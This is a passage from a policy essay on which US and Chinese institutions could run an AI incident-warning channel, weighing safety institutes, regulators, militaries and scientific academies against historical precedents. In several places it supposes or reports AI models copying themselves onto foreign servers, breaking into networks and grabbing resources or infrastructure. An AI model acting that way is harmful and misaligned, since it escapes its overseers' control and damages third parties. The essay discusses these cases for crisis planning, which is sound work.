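China has no equivalent agency. Its self-described counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions launched alongside the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Singer and colleagues trace it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began worrying about AI safety in the late 2010s. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, and both it and the United States founded safety institutes. Well-connected Chinese experts then built a body that could deal with those institutes. Because it was a network, the government did not have to choose one institution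 over its rivals.

CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Two other members are research bodies linked to the industry ministry: the China Center for Information Industry Development, known as CCID, and CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The network's prominent figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. CnAISDA's phone number and address are at Tsinghua.

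CnAISDA's leaders say the Chinese government supports them, and Singer and colleagues find the claim credible, though the exact relationship is unclear. CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. It does not test models, so a CAISI employee with a technical question would have to ask one of its members.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory may be the closest match for CAISI in skill. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing the most serious risks from AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that the framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable danger, with thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of human control. A developer whose model crossed a red line might have to stop developing it or keep it from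 the public. Companies don't have to follow the framework, which the laboratory wrote as an example for them to adopt.

Other Chinese institutions do similar work. CAICT examined fifteen code-writing models from three Chinese developers and rated two high risk. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which was founded in February 2025. He also sits on a United Nations advisory body on AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence runs evaluations too, but in March 2025 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations. The Asia Society expects the listing to make the academy's participation awkward.

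### The Cyberspace Administration of China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of AI services, has the authority that CnAISDA lacks. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could sway public opinion have had to register their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. Cai Qi, in effect Xi Jinping's chief of staff, sits on the Party commission that oversees the CAC, and the Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach senior leaders quickly.

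The CAC can turn to China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT/CC, for technical help. CNCERT/CC and the national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and includes a scheme for grading risks. The standards committee also issued emergency guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels.

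An incident channel needs agreed categories like these and companies that report incidents. Chinese regulations already require incident reports. California requires large developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the reports go to the state. Unless the federal government arranges to receive these reports, the federal official at the American end of the channel might know less about an incident than an official in California.

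The CAC's other work weighs against these strengths. To pass its assessment, a company must show that its model upholds "core socialist values" and meets more familiar requirements, such as avoiding discrimination. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules have so far dealt mainly with content and security, and much less with catastrophes. Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's head since 2018, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department.

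The CAC's connection to the Party should not rule it out, because almost any Chinese body with power over AI companies will answer to the Party. American admirals dealt with the Soviet navy even though the Soviet Communist Party oversaw it and had political officers aboard its ships.

The censorship duties are a harder problem because they affect what counts as an incident. A regulator that also polices political speech might want to report an American model for spreading forbidden opinions in China. American officials could not treat that as a safety matter, and members of Congress would object to any arrangement that seemed to help a censor. The two governments could partly meet this objection by limiting the channel to physical harm, computer intrusions and loss of control. They would need to agree on these limits before the first message, because a dispute over including speech could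 exhaust any goodwill behind the channel.

### How expertise and authority come apart

Tracing a warning through each government is the easiest way to see the Asia Society's "expertise–authority gap". Suppose a company in one country finds that its model has copied itself onto servers in the other.

If the company is American, its own engineers hold the records. CAISI's staff could interpret them if the company chose to share them, and could then judge whether the model was likely to repeat what it did. But they could not order the company to shut the model down, and they have no known permission to tell Beijing. The National Security Agency has far more influence in Washington, and the cybersecurity agency CISA knows how to defend networks, but explaining how a model behaves is not the main job of either. Their officials might well ask CAISI for an explanation. Somebody at the Treasury or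 the White House would still have to approve a message to Beijing.

Expertise is also divided between CAISI and the Energy Department. Since April 2024, the department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help spread nuclear weapons. So CAISI could not answer every question about a nuclear incident from its own work.

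If the company is Chinese, the CAC could demand answers and act against it. The people best able to say what happened might work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has no authority to speak for the government. The Foreign Ministry could contact Washington, but it lacks the technical staff to assess the model and the rank to direct the CAC. China's security ministries would also take an interest and might prefer that nobody contact Washington.

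Pairing CAISI with CnAISDA would leave most of these handovers in place. CAISI can report its own staff's findings, while CnAISDA would have to assemble an answer from several institutions that are independent of it. It is also unclear which CnAISDA member would make the final decision if the laboratories disagreed.

Confidentiality would also suffer. A warning sent to a network may reach all its members, whereas the director of a single agency can name the people who receive it. CnAISDA's members include an institute on the American export blacklist and CCID, which says it does some testing for the military industry. An American official who had details of a dangerous flaw would therefore have good reason to leave those details out of the warning.

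Singer and colleagues point out that Canada, France and India have also built their AI institutes out of existing organisations. Such networks can still be adequate partners for some purposes, such as comparing test methods, where nobody has to answer within the hour. But an urgent warning between rivals needs a named person at each end who is allowed to reply.

The CAC would be a poor match for CAISI for a different reason. The CAC could promise that a Chinese company would stop doing something, but CAISI could not make a comparable promise about an American company, so the Chinese side might reasonably conclude that it was talking to the wrong office.

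### What contact there has been

The two countries' AI testers barely know each other. The Asia Society says American officials, including those at CAISI, have "not engaged seriously" with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended. One such meeting was the 2025 Paris summit, to which China sent a vice-minister of science.

China was also absent when the United States convened an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten founding members were nine countries and the European Union. Members have held joint exercises in which institutes run the same tests on the same models and compare results, so testers learn how much to trust one another's findings. CnAISDA was created after the network began, and by then a new American administration was stressing AI's opportunities over its dangers and the future of the American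 institute was in doubt.

CAISI evaluates models made by Chinese companies, so Chinese institutes may see it as a judge of their country's products. The Asia Society thinks CAISI is an awkward diplomatic partner because of its connection with American assessments of those companies, which are sometimes politicised. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai favours exchanges on testing methods and incident reports, but says China would not accept a minor role in frameworks that the United States defines alone.

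Access to models is another source of suspicion. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model without examining it. Officials in Washington can easily interpret this as a request for American technology. The two sides could avoid the dispute at first by having each institute run an agreed test on its own country's models and report only how well the test worked.

Scientists from the two countries have got to know one another somewhat through unofficial meetings, but no one at those meetings can commit a government. The lack of official contact is a weakness that could be fixed over time. The two navies also had no annual review until they reached an agreement, and the two sides could begin comparing tests without a treaty.

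### The computer emergency response precedent

Computer security has the nearest working example of technical staff passing warnings across borders. A computer emergency response team (CERT) collects reports of attacks and software flaws and helps those affected. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University set up the first one in 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of machines. Many countries now have a national team, and the teams contact one another directly.

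A typical message between teams identifies a machine in the recipient's country that is attacking computers in the sender's, gives the times of the attacks, and asks the recipient to deal with it. The sender need not know who is behind the attack. The machine's owner may also be a victim, so the recipient can act without admitting anything. An AI channel would carry very similar notifications. An AI agent that has broken into a hospital's network leaves much the same traces as a human intruder, and a response team could report the break-in before anyone had worked out whether the intruder was an AI or a human.

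This system has worked between the United States and China within narrow limits. In June 2013, CNCERT/CC's director, Huang Chengqing, complained in the Chinese press that American officials were publicising hacking cases they had never brought to his team. He said his team had dealt promptly with most of the cases they did bring. His account was self-serving, but it suggests that the technical link worked and that American officials sometimes preferred to make accusations publicly rather than use it.

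The higher-level political talks fared worse than that link. The two governments set up a working group on cyber issues in 2013. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and China suspended the group. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed on a new dialogue about cybercrime. They promised timely answers to each other's requests for information and planned a hotline for cases that got stuck. A successor to that dialogue met in October 2017 and then lapsed.

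These breakdowns resemble the 1985 disruption of the navies' annual review. The 2014 indictment concerned espionage, which the response teams do not control, but it ended the talks that might have given their work more support. Triolo says an AI channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

The precedent also suggests that CNCERT/CC and CISA would be a better pair than CAISI and CnAISDA for incidents involving intrusions. CNCERT/CC's job is to handle emergencies, and it helped to write China's main document on AI risks. CISA, its natural American counterpart, has defended government and civilian networks for years. Neither would be the best judge of why a model had misbehaved. CNCERT/CC also works closely with the CAC, so American officials would have some of the same worries about it.

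### Applying the five tests

CAISI and the Chinese laboratories do well on first-hand knowledge, but they mostly see models under test, and many incidents will come from AI agents already in use. Sayash Kapoor, a specialist in evaluating agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave in real settings, even for tasks as simple as booking a flight. After an incident, testers would often depend on a company's account of what its agent had done.

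Safety institutes and civilian regulators would have a stake in the channel, as the Soviet navy did in its own, mainly because running it would raise their standing. CAISI has a small budget and an uncertain future, so it would gain a good deal from a job that no other agency had. CnAISDA exists largely to deal with foreign institutes and would lose much of its purpose if they stopped talking to it. The CAC has plenty of other business and would lose little if the channel failed.

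The US and Chinese safety institutes are not currently matching counterparts. Individual testers could understand one another well enough, but their organisations differ in form and power. CISA and CNCERT/CC are a closer match.

The institutes are weakest on authority. CAISI cannot change a company's conduct, and it seems to need permission even to publish its own results, so it is unlikely to be free to write to Beijing without approval. CnAISDA and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have no power over other organisations' models. The CAC has power over Chinese companies, though it would probably need approval from above before discussing an incident with the United States.

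The CAC's stable leadership gives it an advantage in staying power. Zhuang has run it for eight years, while CAISI lost two directors in four months without any crisis abroad. Neither body has had to keep a US–China channel open during a dispute between the two governments, so the CERT history is the closest evidence, and it is only moderately encouraging.

### Whether the channel could strengthen its owners

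One reply is that the institutes have these failings in late 2026, but the channel itself could change that. If Washington sent CAISI to the talks, Beijing would have to find people who could discuss testing in the same detail. The Asia Society thinks the dialogue could lead China to concentrate its testing in a smaller, more powerful group of CnAISDA members, and would welcome that. American officials who had promised to send warnings would have to decide who writes them, and might then give CAISI the money and legal powers it lacks.

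The Chinese half of this argument has some precedent, since China created CnAISDA largely because other countries had institutes and it wanted a body that could meet them. But that pressure only led China to create a representative, and testing stayed with the organizations already doing it. More talks might produce a more impressive delegation without giving its members new powers.

Events in the United States since the September summit give less support to the reply. CAISI's senior staff have been moving towards the White House, and Trump has put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. The named members of Clayton's Super Intelligence Force include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. A strong CAISI could still emerge from this arrangement, but the administration has not yet appointed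 a permanent director for it.

Building the necessary institutions would also take time. The Asia Society expects the wider process to last at least one to two years, and AI incidents will happen in the meantime. The two governments could begin with technical exchanges and leave urgent warnings to someone else until the institutes were ready. The make-up of the Chinese delegation may be an early sign of Beijing's intentions, and the Asia Society is watching for whether it includes Zeng Yi.

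## The militaries

The armed forces could start handling urgent warnings sooner than the AI institutes, which may need a year or two to prepare. They are the closest match to the navies that ran the Incidents at Sea Agreement. They keep people on duty at all hours and train them to write short factual reports. The American and Chinese militaries already have a telephone line and several sets of regular talks, and they will operate AI-controlled vehicles and weapons near one another.

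In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Christian Ruhl (2024), who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, imagines an American autonomous system in the South China Sea that malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm. The US military might then want to tell the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, that nobody had intended what the machine was doing.

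A naval officer could say what the machine was, whether it was armed and whether anyone could still recall it, while a Treasury official or an AI tester would have to ask the navy. On the Chinese side, the officer deciding whether to shoot would need this information most.

Such accidents may become more common. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. Commanders who decide faster have less time to find out whether a strange movement is a mistake.

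The naval model has support in both countries. As Ruhl notes, the US National Security Commission on AI suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement, and Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, has cited the same agreement as a guide to managing the rivalry.

### The lines and what each is for

The Defense Telephone Link connects the two defence establishments at the level of the US defense secretary. American officials announced it on 29 February 2008, after years of talks and after President George W. Bush had raised it with China's president, Hu Jintao (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). Robert Gates, then defense secretary, tested it that April by congratulating his Chinese counterpart on a promotion (DVIDS, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*, 2008). The two sides added video in 2015. They also chose the link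 as a way to send the notices of major military activities they had agreed on in 2014.

To use the military hotline, one capital asks the other for a call. The other has 48 hours or more to respond, though nothing stops officials from talking immediately, according to Knickmeyer (2023) in *'It just rang'*. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, instead say the caller must give 48 hours' notice. On either account, an AI agent moving through computer networks could do most of its damage before the call took place.

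Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998, senior US and Chinese officers meet once a year, and working groups also meet, to review encounters at sea and in the air and reduce the risk of misjudgement, as Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 explains. When the two sides met in Shanghai in November 2026, they reviewed how they had followed their joint rules for such encounters and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The American delegation included officers from the Pacific Fleet, the Pacific Air Forces and the Coast Guard, whose crews encounter Chinese ships and aircraft. These meetings are the closest US–China equivalent to the US and Soviet navies' annual review.

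At the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, policy officials from the two defence establishments discuss the military relationship as a whole. They held the seventeenth round in January 2024. The talks would be no use for an urgent warning, but officials could use them to agree on how to send one.

A separate working group handles crisis communications. It met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, when Cynthia Carras, a civilian Pentagon official, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei discussed additional channels and faster communication, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Pentagon calls the meeting annual. The two sides set up a group for this purpose in 2020, but the Chinese defence ministry counted the 2026 meeting as only the fourth, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues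 with U.S* (2026).

The two governments are also drafting a memorandum on crisis prevention and communication, which China's Foreign Ministry announced on 26 September, the day after the White House announced the AI channel. It was still unfinished in early December, and disagreements within the American administration had slowed it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two sides' public accounts of their November meetings do not mention AI.

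### Calls that nobody took

Americans who doubt these lines usually cite failed calls during the crises of 1999, 2001 and 2023. The calls failed for different reasons, and only the 2023 call went through the military line.

In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was an accident. President Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin on a presidential telephone link that the two countries had announced the year before. Jiang was angry, and according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), he refused the call for several days and suspended military contacts.

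In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane, which landed on China's Hainan Island with its crew. Accounts differ on who called whom. Pacific Forum (2022) says that nobody used the presidential hotline and that China answered no calls for 24 hours, while Karson and Koh say calls on that hotline went unanswered. Freeman and McFarland describe a 12-hour wait before the Foreign Ministry took a call from the American ambassador. According to Geographical's *Why the US and China's relationship is vital*, Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, finally found her Chinese counterpart, who was visiting Argentina, and had the Argentines take a phone to him at a barbecue.

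Chinese officials most likely stayed silent in 2001 because they had no instructions. Freeman and McFarland argue that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the United States in a crisis until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. This is an inference about how the government works rather than testimony from Chinese officials involved at the time.

The 2023 failure did involve the Defense Telephone Link. On 4 February an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Wei declined, and his ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. The equipment worked, and the 48-hour allowance made no difference, because China received the request and refused it in protest.

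The Americans had also tried the link in March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship. "No one answered. It just rang," Kristen Gunness, who was advising the US Navy's leadership at the time, told Knickmeyer. Officials did not speak until about a day later. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The crew acknowledged the Americans' radio requests to return it and then ignored them, and neither side appears to have used the link. Of these cases, this is the closest to Ruhl's example, and the Chinese crew knew whose drone it was.

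The best-known success came in the autumn of 2020, when the PLA feared that President Trump might order a surprise attack before the American election. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, used the link to tell his counterpart that no attack was coming. Freeman and McFarland say this differed from the balloon incident because China thought American military action might be imminent and wanted to hear otherwise. On that reasoning, Chinese officers would probably take a call about an AI agent in their power grid if they feared it was the start of an attack, but would have less reason to take one about an accident that Beijing had already decided to blame on the United States.

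### Why Chinese officers wait

The PLA answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The defence minister deals with foreign militaries but does not command the forces, so even if Wei had taken Austin's call, he could not have given orders to a ship or a missile unit.

Party control is only a partial explanation, because the Soviet navy was also under a Communist Party. But the Soviet leadership had approved the 1972 agreement, so the admirals already had permission to discuss their ships' conduct. Chinese officers have similar permission for the yearly maritime talks, but they seem to have none for an emergency.

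David Sedney, who negotiated the current system for the Pentagon, told Knickmeyer that Chinese staff would answer test calls and accept good wishes on Chinese holidays. On more sensitive subjects, they would promise to check with their leaders, and "nothing would happen." Freeman and McFarland add that lower-level officials who dealt directly with a foreign government could face accusations of foreign influence. A Chinese duty officer therefore takes a personal risk by replying quickly and can mostly avoid it by waiting.

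Chinese leaders also doubt that hotlines benefit them. According to the experts whom Freeman and McFarland cite, Beijing thinks crisis lines and codes of conduct make American patrols near China look legitimate, and make the Americans bolder by giving them a way to talk themselves out of trouble. Some Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage. Hu Bo of Peking University argues, less combatively, that the US and Soviet militaries were roughly balanced, while China is weaker than the United States and so cannot be as open.

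These objections are a serious problem for Ruhl's scenario. An American drone near the Chinese coast is the kind of activity Beijing wants to stop. If an American officer explained that the drone had malfunctioned, the Chinese side might well reply that it should not have been there. An accident in a company's computers in California would not raise that objection. The military lines may therefore work least well for military incidents, even though officers understand those better than any others.

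A text link might ease the problem of discretion. Freeman and McFarland report Ruhl's suggestion of a system that sends written messages and lets the recipient confirm receipt without formally replying. A Chinese duty officer could then acknowledge a warning, and the Americans would at least know that it was being passed up the chain of command. The system would not help if a leader read the message and chose not to answer.

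### How fragile military channels are

Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research organisation, do not want the militaries to run the AI channel. They accept that political shocks can disrupt any US–China channel but think military institutions "may be especially sensitive" to them. They suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with technical help from the government's AI testing centre, and that the Foreign Ministry work with the Cyberspace Administration of China on the Chinese side.

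The events of 2022 are good evidence for their view. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan that August, neither Austin nor Milley could reach his Chinese counterpart, and China called off several military dialogues. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says Beijing suspended the hotline too. Karson and Koh say it never formally did so but left the Defense Telephone Link dormant, which would make little practical difference to a caller. Ely Ratner, the assistant secretary of defense, complained to senators in 2023 that China shut channels to show displeasure and reopened them to show pleasure.

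The same disputes disrupted civilian talks too. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, notes that after Pelosi's visit China also suspended talks on climate change and law enforcement. Washington cancelled Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing over the balloon. China suspended the cyber working group over the 2014 hacking indictments of PLA officers, yet the two defence establishments still concluded two memoranda that year, one on notifying each other of major activities and the other on behaviour at sea and in the air. Karson and Koh also cite the unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001, but those were made to political leaders and diplomats.

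Military talks have also come back each time. In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to resume calls between regional commanders. Policy talks followed in January 2024 and maritime talks in April, according to a Pentagon account of a later video call between Austin and China's new defence minister, Dong Jun. That September Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, spoke by video with the general in charge of China's Southern Theater Command. Two months later Dong refused to meet Austin, the first breakdown in a year according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024).

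The refusal did not start another long freeze. Hegseth and Dong met in Malaysia in the autumn of 2025, and defence policy talks took place in Washington that December, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Chief and US Pacific Command Head Reportedly Preparing for a Diplomatic* (2026). Maritime delegations met in Hawaii in May 2026 and again in Shanghai in November. The Shanghai meeting began two days after Washington announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips, but it is only weak evidence that military talks can survive such disputes, because it overlapped with a friendly summit between the two presidents.

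Military talks have resumed after past breakdowns, which shows that both governments value them. But after Pelosi's visit, the main talks took about seventeen months to resume and required a decision by the two presidents. An insulated channel has to work during a dispute, so IAPS is right to be wary of relying on the militaries. IAPS also claims that civilian agencies would do better. This is plausible but has less evidence behind it, because the two countries have had few civilian crisis lines to compare, and the cybercrime hotline was part of a dialogue that soon lapsed.

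### What the presidents agreed in Lima and Shenzhen

The two countries' presidents have reached two understandings on military AI, which officers could build on. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The affirmation covers only that decision. It does not keep AI out of the systems that detect missiles or advise commanders, where an error could mislead the people deciding. It also does not require either country to report accidents or let anyone check its systems, and later presidents can ignore it because it is a political statement rather than a treaty. Within days of the affirmation, China's defense minister, Dong Jun, refused to meet the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin.

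Nuclear risk may still be one of the easier subjects for officials to discuss. Kimmel asked seven former US officials to rate twelve possible topics for an AI dialogue with China. They gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The sample is tiny and came from his own contacts, but all seven have taken part in many talks with China.

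The understanding reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 is broader and less certain. It is known mainly from Bessent's CNBC interview, in which he said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human involved, as The Straits Times reported. A rule covering "any" decision would apply to a drone choosing where to fly, but one limited to "major" operations might exclude nearly everything a single drone does. Bessent did not define either word or say what a person has to do to count as involved.

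In China's account of the meeting, as relayed by Global Times, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, without mentioning military decisions. The same day, Trump and Xi issued a joint declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, that promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Nine days later, neither the US nor China had explained how their understanding on military AI would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

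For now, Shenzhen doesn't commit the two militaries to anything an outsider could check. It may commit Trump politically, since his Treasury secretary announced it as an achievement. Beijing has been cautious about such promises before. By June 2024, more than fifty governments had endorsed an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but China had declined to sign, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Neither understanding requires an officer to call the other side when something goes wrong.

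### Models outside military command

Companies build and run most frontier models, which limits the militaries more than any weakness in their telephone lines. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, the companies held the records. A military officer would have learned what happened from the companies or from another agency, and could not have ordered either company to stop an experiment. Kimmel finds that in both countries much of the expertise lies in companies, universities and AI safety organisations.

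In Ruhl's second scenario, China learns that an advanced AI from a civilian laboratory in a third country has begun accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Beijing may want to reach Washington within minutes, and a military line could carry the message. But the people at each end would know little about stock markets or the model, and would have to find someone who did.

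The militaries could use the channel to deny attacks they had not carried out. American officials accuse Chinese hackers of planting malicious software in American power, water and transport systems for use in a war, so if a Chinese company's AI agent turned up in an American port's network, the Pentagon would suspect an attack. The PLA would know whether the intrusion was one of its own operations, whereas a civilian regulator might not. But the PLA would also deny a real operation, so its denial would need support from technical evidence held by the company.

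### The militaries against the five tests

The militaries know far more first-hand about their own drones, ships and weapons than any other candidate does, but they have little first-hand knowledge of commercial models that misbehave on a company's servers.

The two militaries have a stake in the channel, but a smaller one than the US and Soviet navies had in 1972. A collision between warships could kill hundreds of sailors, whereas a drone crash may cost only money. The danger is that the other side misreads the crash and fires at a crewed ship. The PLA's stake is harder to judge because some Chinese strategists think uncertainty restrains the Americans, and an officer who believes that has a reason not to use a hotline.

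Officers in the two countries do the same kind of work, but their posts do not match exactly. The American defense secretary commands forces through the president's authority, while the Chinese minister who takes his calls commands none. Regional commanders are better matched. In late summer 2026, Paparo met in Canada with General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait and the East China Sea. The two men control the forces most likely to encounter each other.

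American officers lower in the chain of command may have the authority to speak to a foreign counterpart in real time, while Chinese officers wait for the leadership's approval. Both militaries can change how their own units behave, as the US and Soviet navies did, but neither runs the companies that build frontier models.

The militaries do worst on staying power. Beijing has repeatedly cut military contact to make a political point, and it turned down a call on the Defense Telephone Link in the kind of crisis the Americans thought it was built for. The maritime talks have recovered well and could discuss drone accidents every year without a new treaty. How well the militaries could handle urgent warnings depends largely on whether the unfinished crisis memorandum lets a duty officer acknowledge a message before the leadership has decided what to say.

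## Scientific academies and unofficial expert groups

China broke off military talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, but an unofficial AI dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had begun three years earlier continued. It has also continued through a pandemic and two changes of American administration, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus essay by Yaqi Li, a recent graduate. Such groups can keep meeting when official talks stop partly because their members, who include scientists, former officials and other specialists, can't make commitments on behalf of a government.

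The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, argue that technical facts are not ideological and that scientists tend to respect one another's work whatever their politics. Their dialogues can therefore take up subjects too sensitive for official talks. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, says that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions and that governments keep "total deniability" about the results of unofficial ones. For example, a Chinese researcher could tell an American one that a common safety test misses a certain kind of failure without either government admitting anything.

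### The American and Soviet academies

The best precedent comes from nuclear weapons. The US National Academy of Sciences had exchanged visitors with its Soviet counterpart since 1959. In early 1980 its council voted 10 to 3 to suspend joint seminars, workshops and new projects for six months, as Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980) reported. The council was protesting the internal exile of Andrei Sakharov, a dissident physicist. The suspension lasted until 1985, but the council exempted a planned series of arms control talks, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004).

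The academy created its Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) that year to hold those talks. Soviet scientists needed the Communist Party's permission to join them. A top-secret Party file, published in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016), shows the Central Committee's secretaries approving a first meeting in December 1980. The secretaries told the Soviet academy to clear its delegates and their instructions with the Foreign Ministry and the Party's science department, then submit them for confirmation.

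The two groups met in June 1981 to explore the idea, began regular meetings in January 1982 and had held thirty by 2004. Yevgeny Velikhov, who chaired the Soviet side, recalled in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov* (1997) that they met twice a year and that 1983 was probably the most important time. Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 that year. The meetings were private and produced no joint statements, though the Americans kept their government informed.

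The arms-control talks lasted through some very bad years, but the scientists themselves stopped much of the academies' other work because many American members felt strongly about Sakharov. A professional body has its own principles and may break off contact over an issue that neither government's diplomats would have allowed to interfere with it.

### Finding a partner in China

CISAC had more trouble finding a counterpart in China. When the American academy proposed similar talks there, the Chinese Academy of Sciences replied that, as a civilian institution, it was not the proper partner. Wang (2019) recounts this in *Controlled Exchanges*, drawing on diaries and memoirs.

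CISAC's chairman, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, was already advising China on building a particle collider. On 23 May 1988, accompanied only by an undergraduate who took notes, he met about thirty Chinese scientists and analysts in Beijing, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the weapons programme, stayed away, but T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate who knew both men, arranged for them to have lunch the next day.

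At the meeting, one Chinese speaker worried that scientists who took government money for the talks would not speak independently. Panofsky replied that he knew China had no real equivalent of the American academy, but that informal discussions would still be valuable.

The first formal session, that October, showed how specialists can assess each other's technical arguments. Hu Side, a Chinese weapons scientist, explained why he saw little military value in a treaty limiting nuclear tests to 10 kilotons. The primary, the first stage of a hydrogen bomb, usually has a smaller yield than that, and he regarded it as the main problem for designers. The limit would therefore have left them free to test the part that most needed testing. The American delegation included Michael May, a weapons designer who could judge the argument himself.

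Years later, Hu revealed that Zhu had needed clearance from the Central Military Commission. The Chinese delegates reported to Zhu every night, and he suggested what they should ask and say. The talks were much more official than they looked, which may have made them more useful, since American arguments reached the head of the weapons programme within hours.

Zhu became chairman of a permanent counterpart to CISAC in 1991, three years after Panofsky's first meeting with the weapons scientists. All its members were government employees. Meetings planned in the United States for 1989 or 1990 had apparently never happened, most likely because the American academy halted exchanges after the Tiananmen crackdown. The two groups met again in California in October 1991. In 1999, American accusations that China had stolen nuclear secrets disrupted scientific contacts again and ended a related programme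 between the two countries' weapons laboratories.

Even with those gaps, CISAC had only three chairmen during the first thirty years of its talks with China, while the United States had six presidents.

### What the arms-control talks achieved

Panofsky credited an earlier group of American scientists with helping to persuade the Soviet Union that missile defences and offensive missiles had to be considered together, the idea behind the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Richard Garwin, CISAC's longest-serving member, counted China's signing of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 among the achievements of the talks with Zhu's group.

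These men were judging their own work, and not everyone who was there agrees with them. Panofsky thought CISAC had probably helped convince China to give up its claim to "peaceful nuclear explosions", blasts for civilian purposes. He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist who had defended such explosions, said he changed his mind because of the pollution they would cause, not because of anything Panofsky said. Wang can't settle such questions because the talks were confidential and most of the Chinese archives are closed. He also notes that Zhu and his colleagues used what they knew of international developments to advise on weapons. As a test ban came closer in 1992, they persuaded their government to speed up its remaining tests.

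Panofsky had doubts about how much shared standards of evidence could help scientists agree. In 1959 he led the American side in technical talks in Geneva on how to detect nuclear tests in space. He later called the attempt to keep the science separate from the politics "essentially a failure". Whenever the two sides disagreed, the Soviet scientists said detection would be easier than the Americans thought, which suited the Soviet government.

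Scientists investigating an AI incident could divide in the same way. They might agree on which machine an AI agent entered and when, but they would find it harder to agree on whether the agent's developer had been careless if the answer decided which country was to blame.

### The AI dialogues

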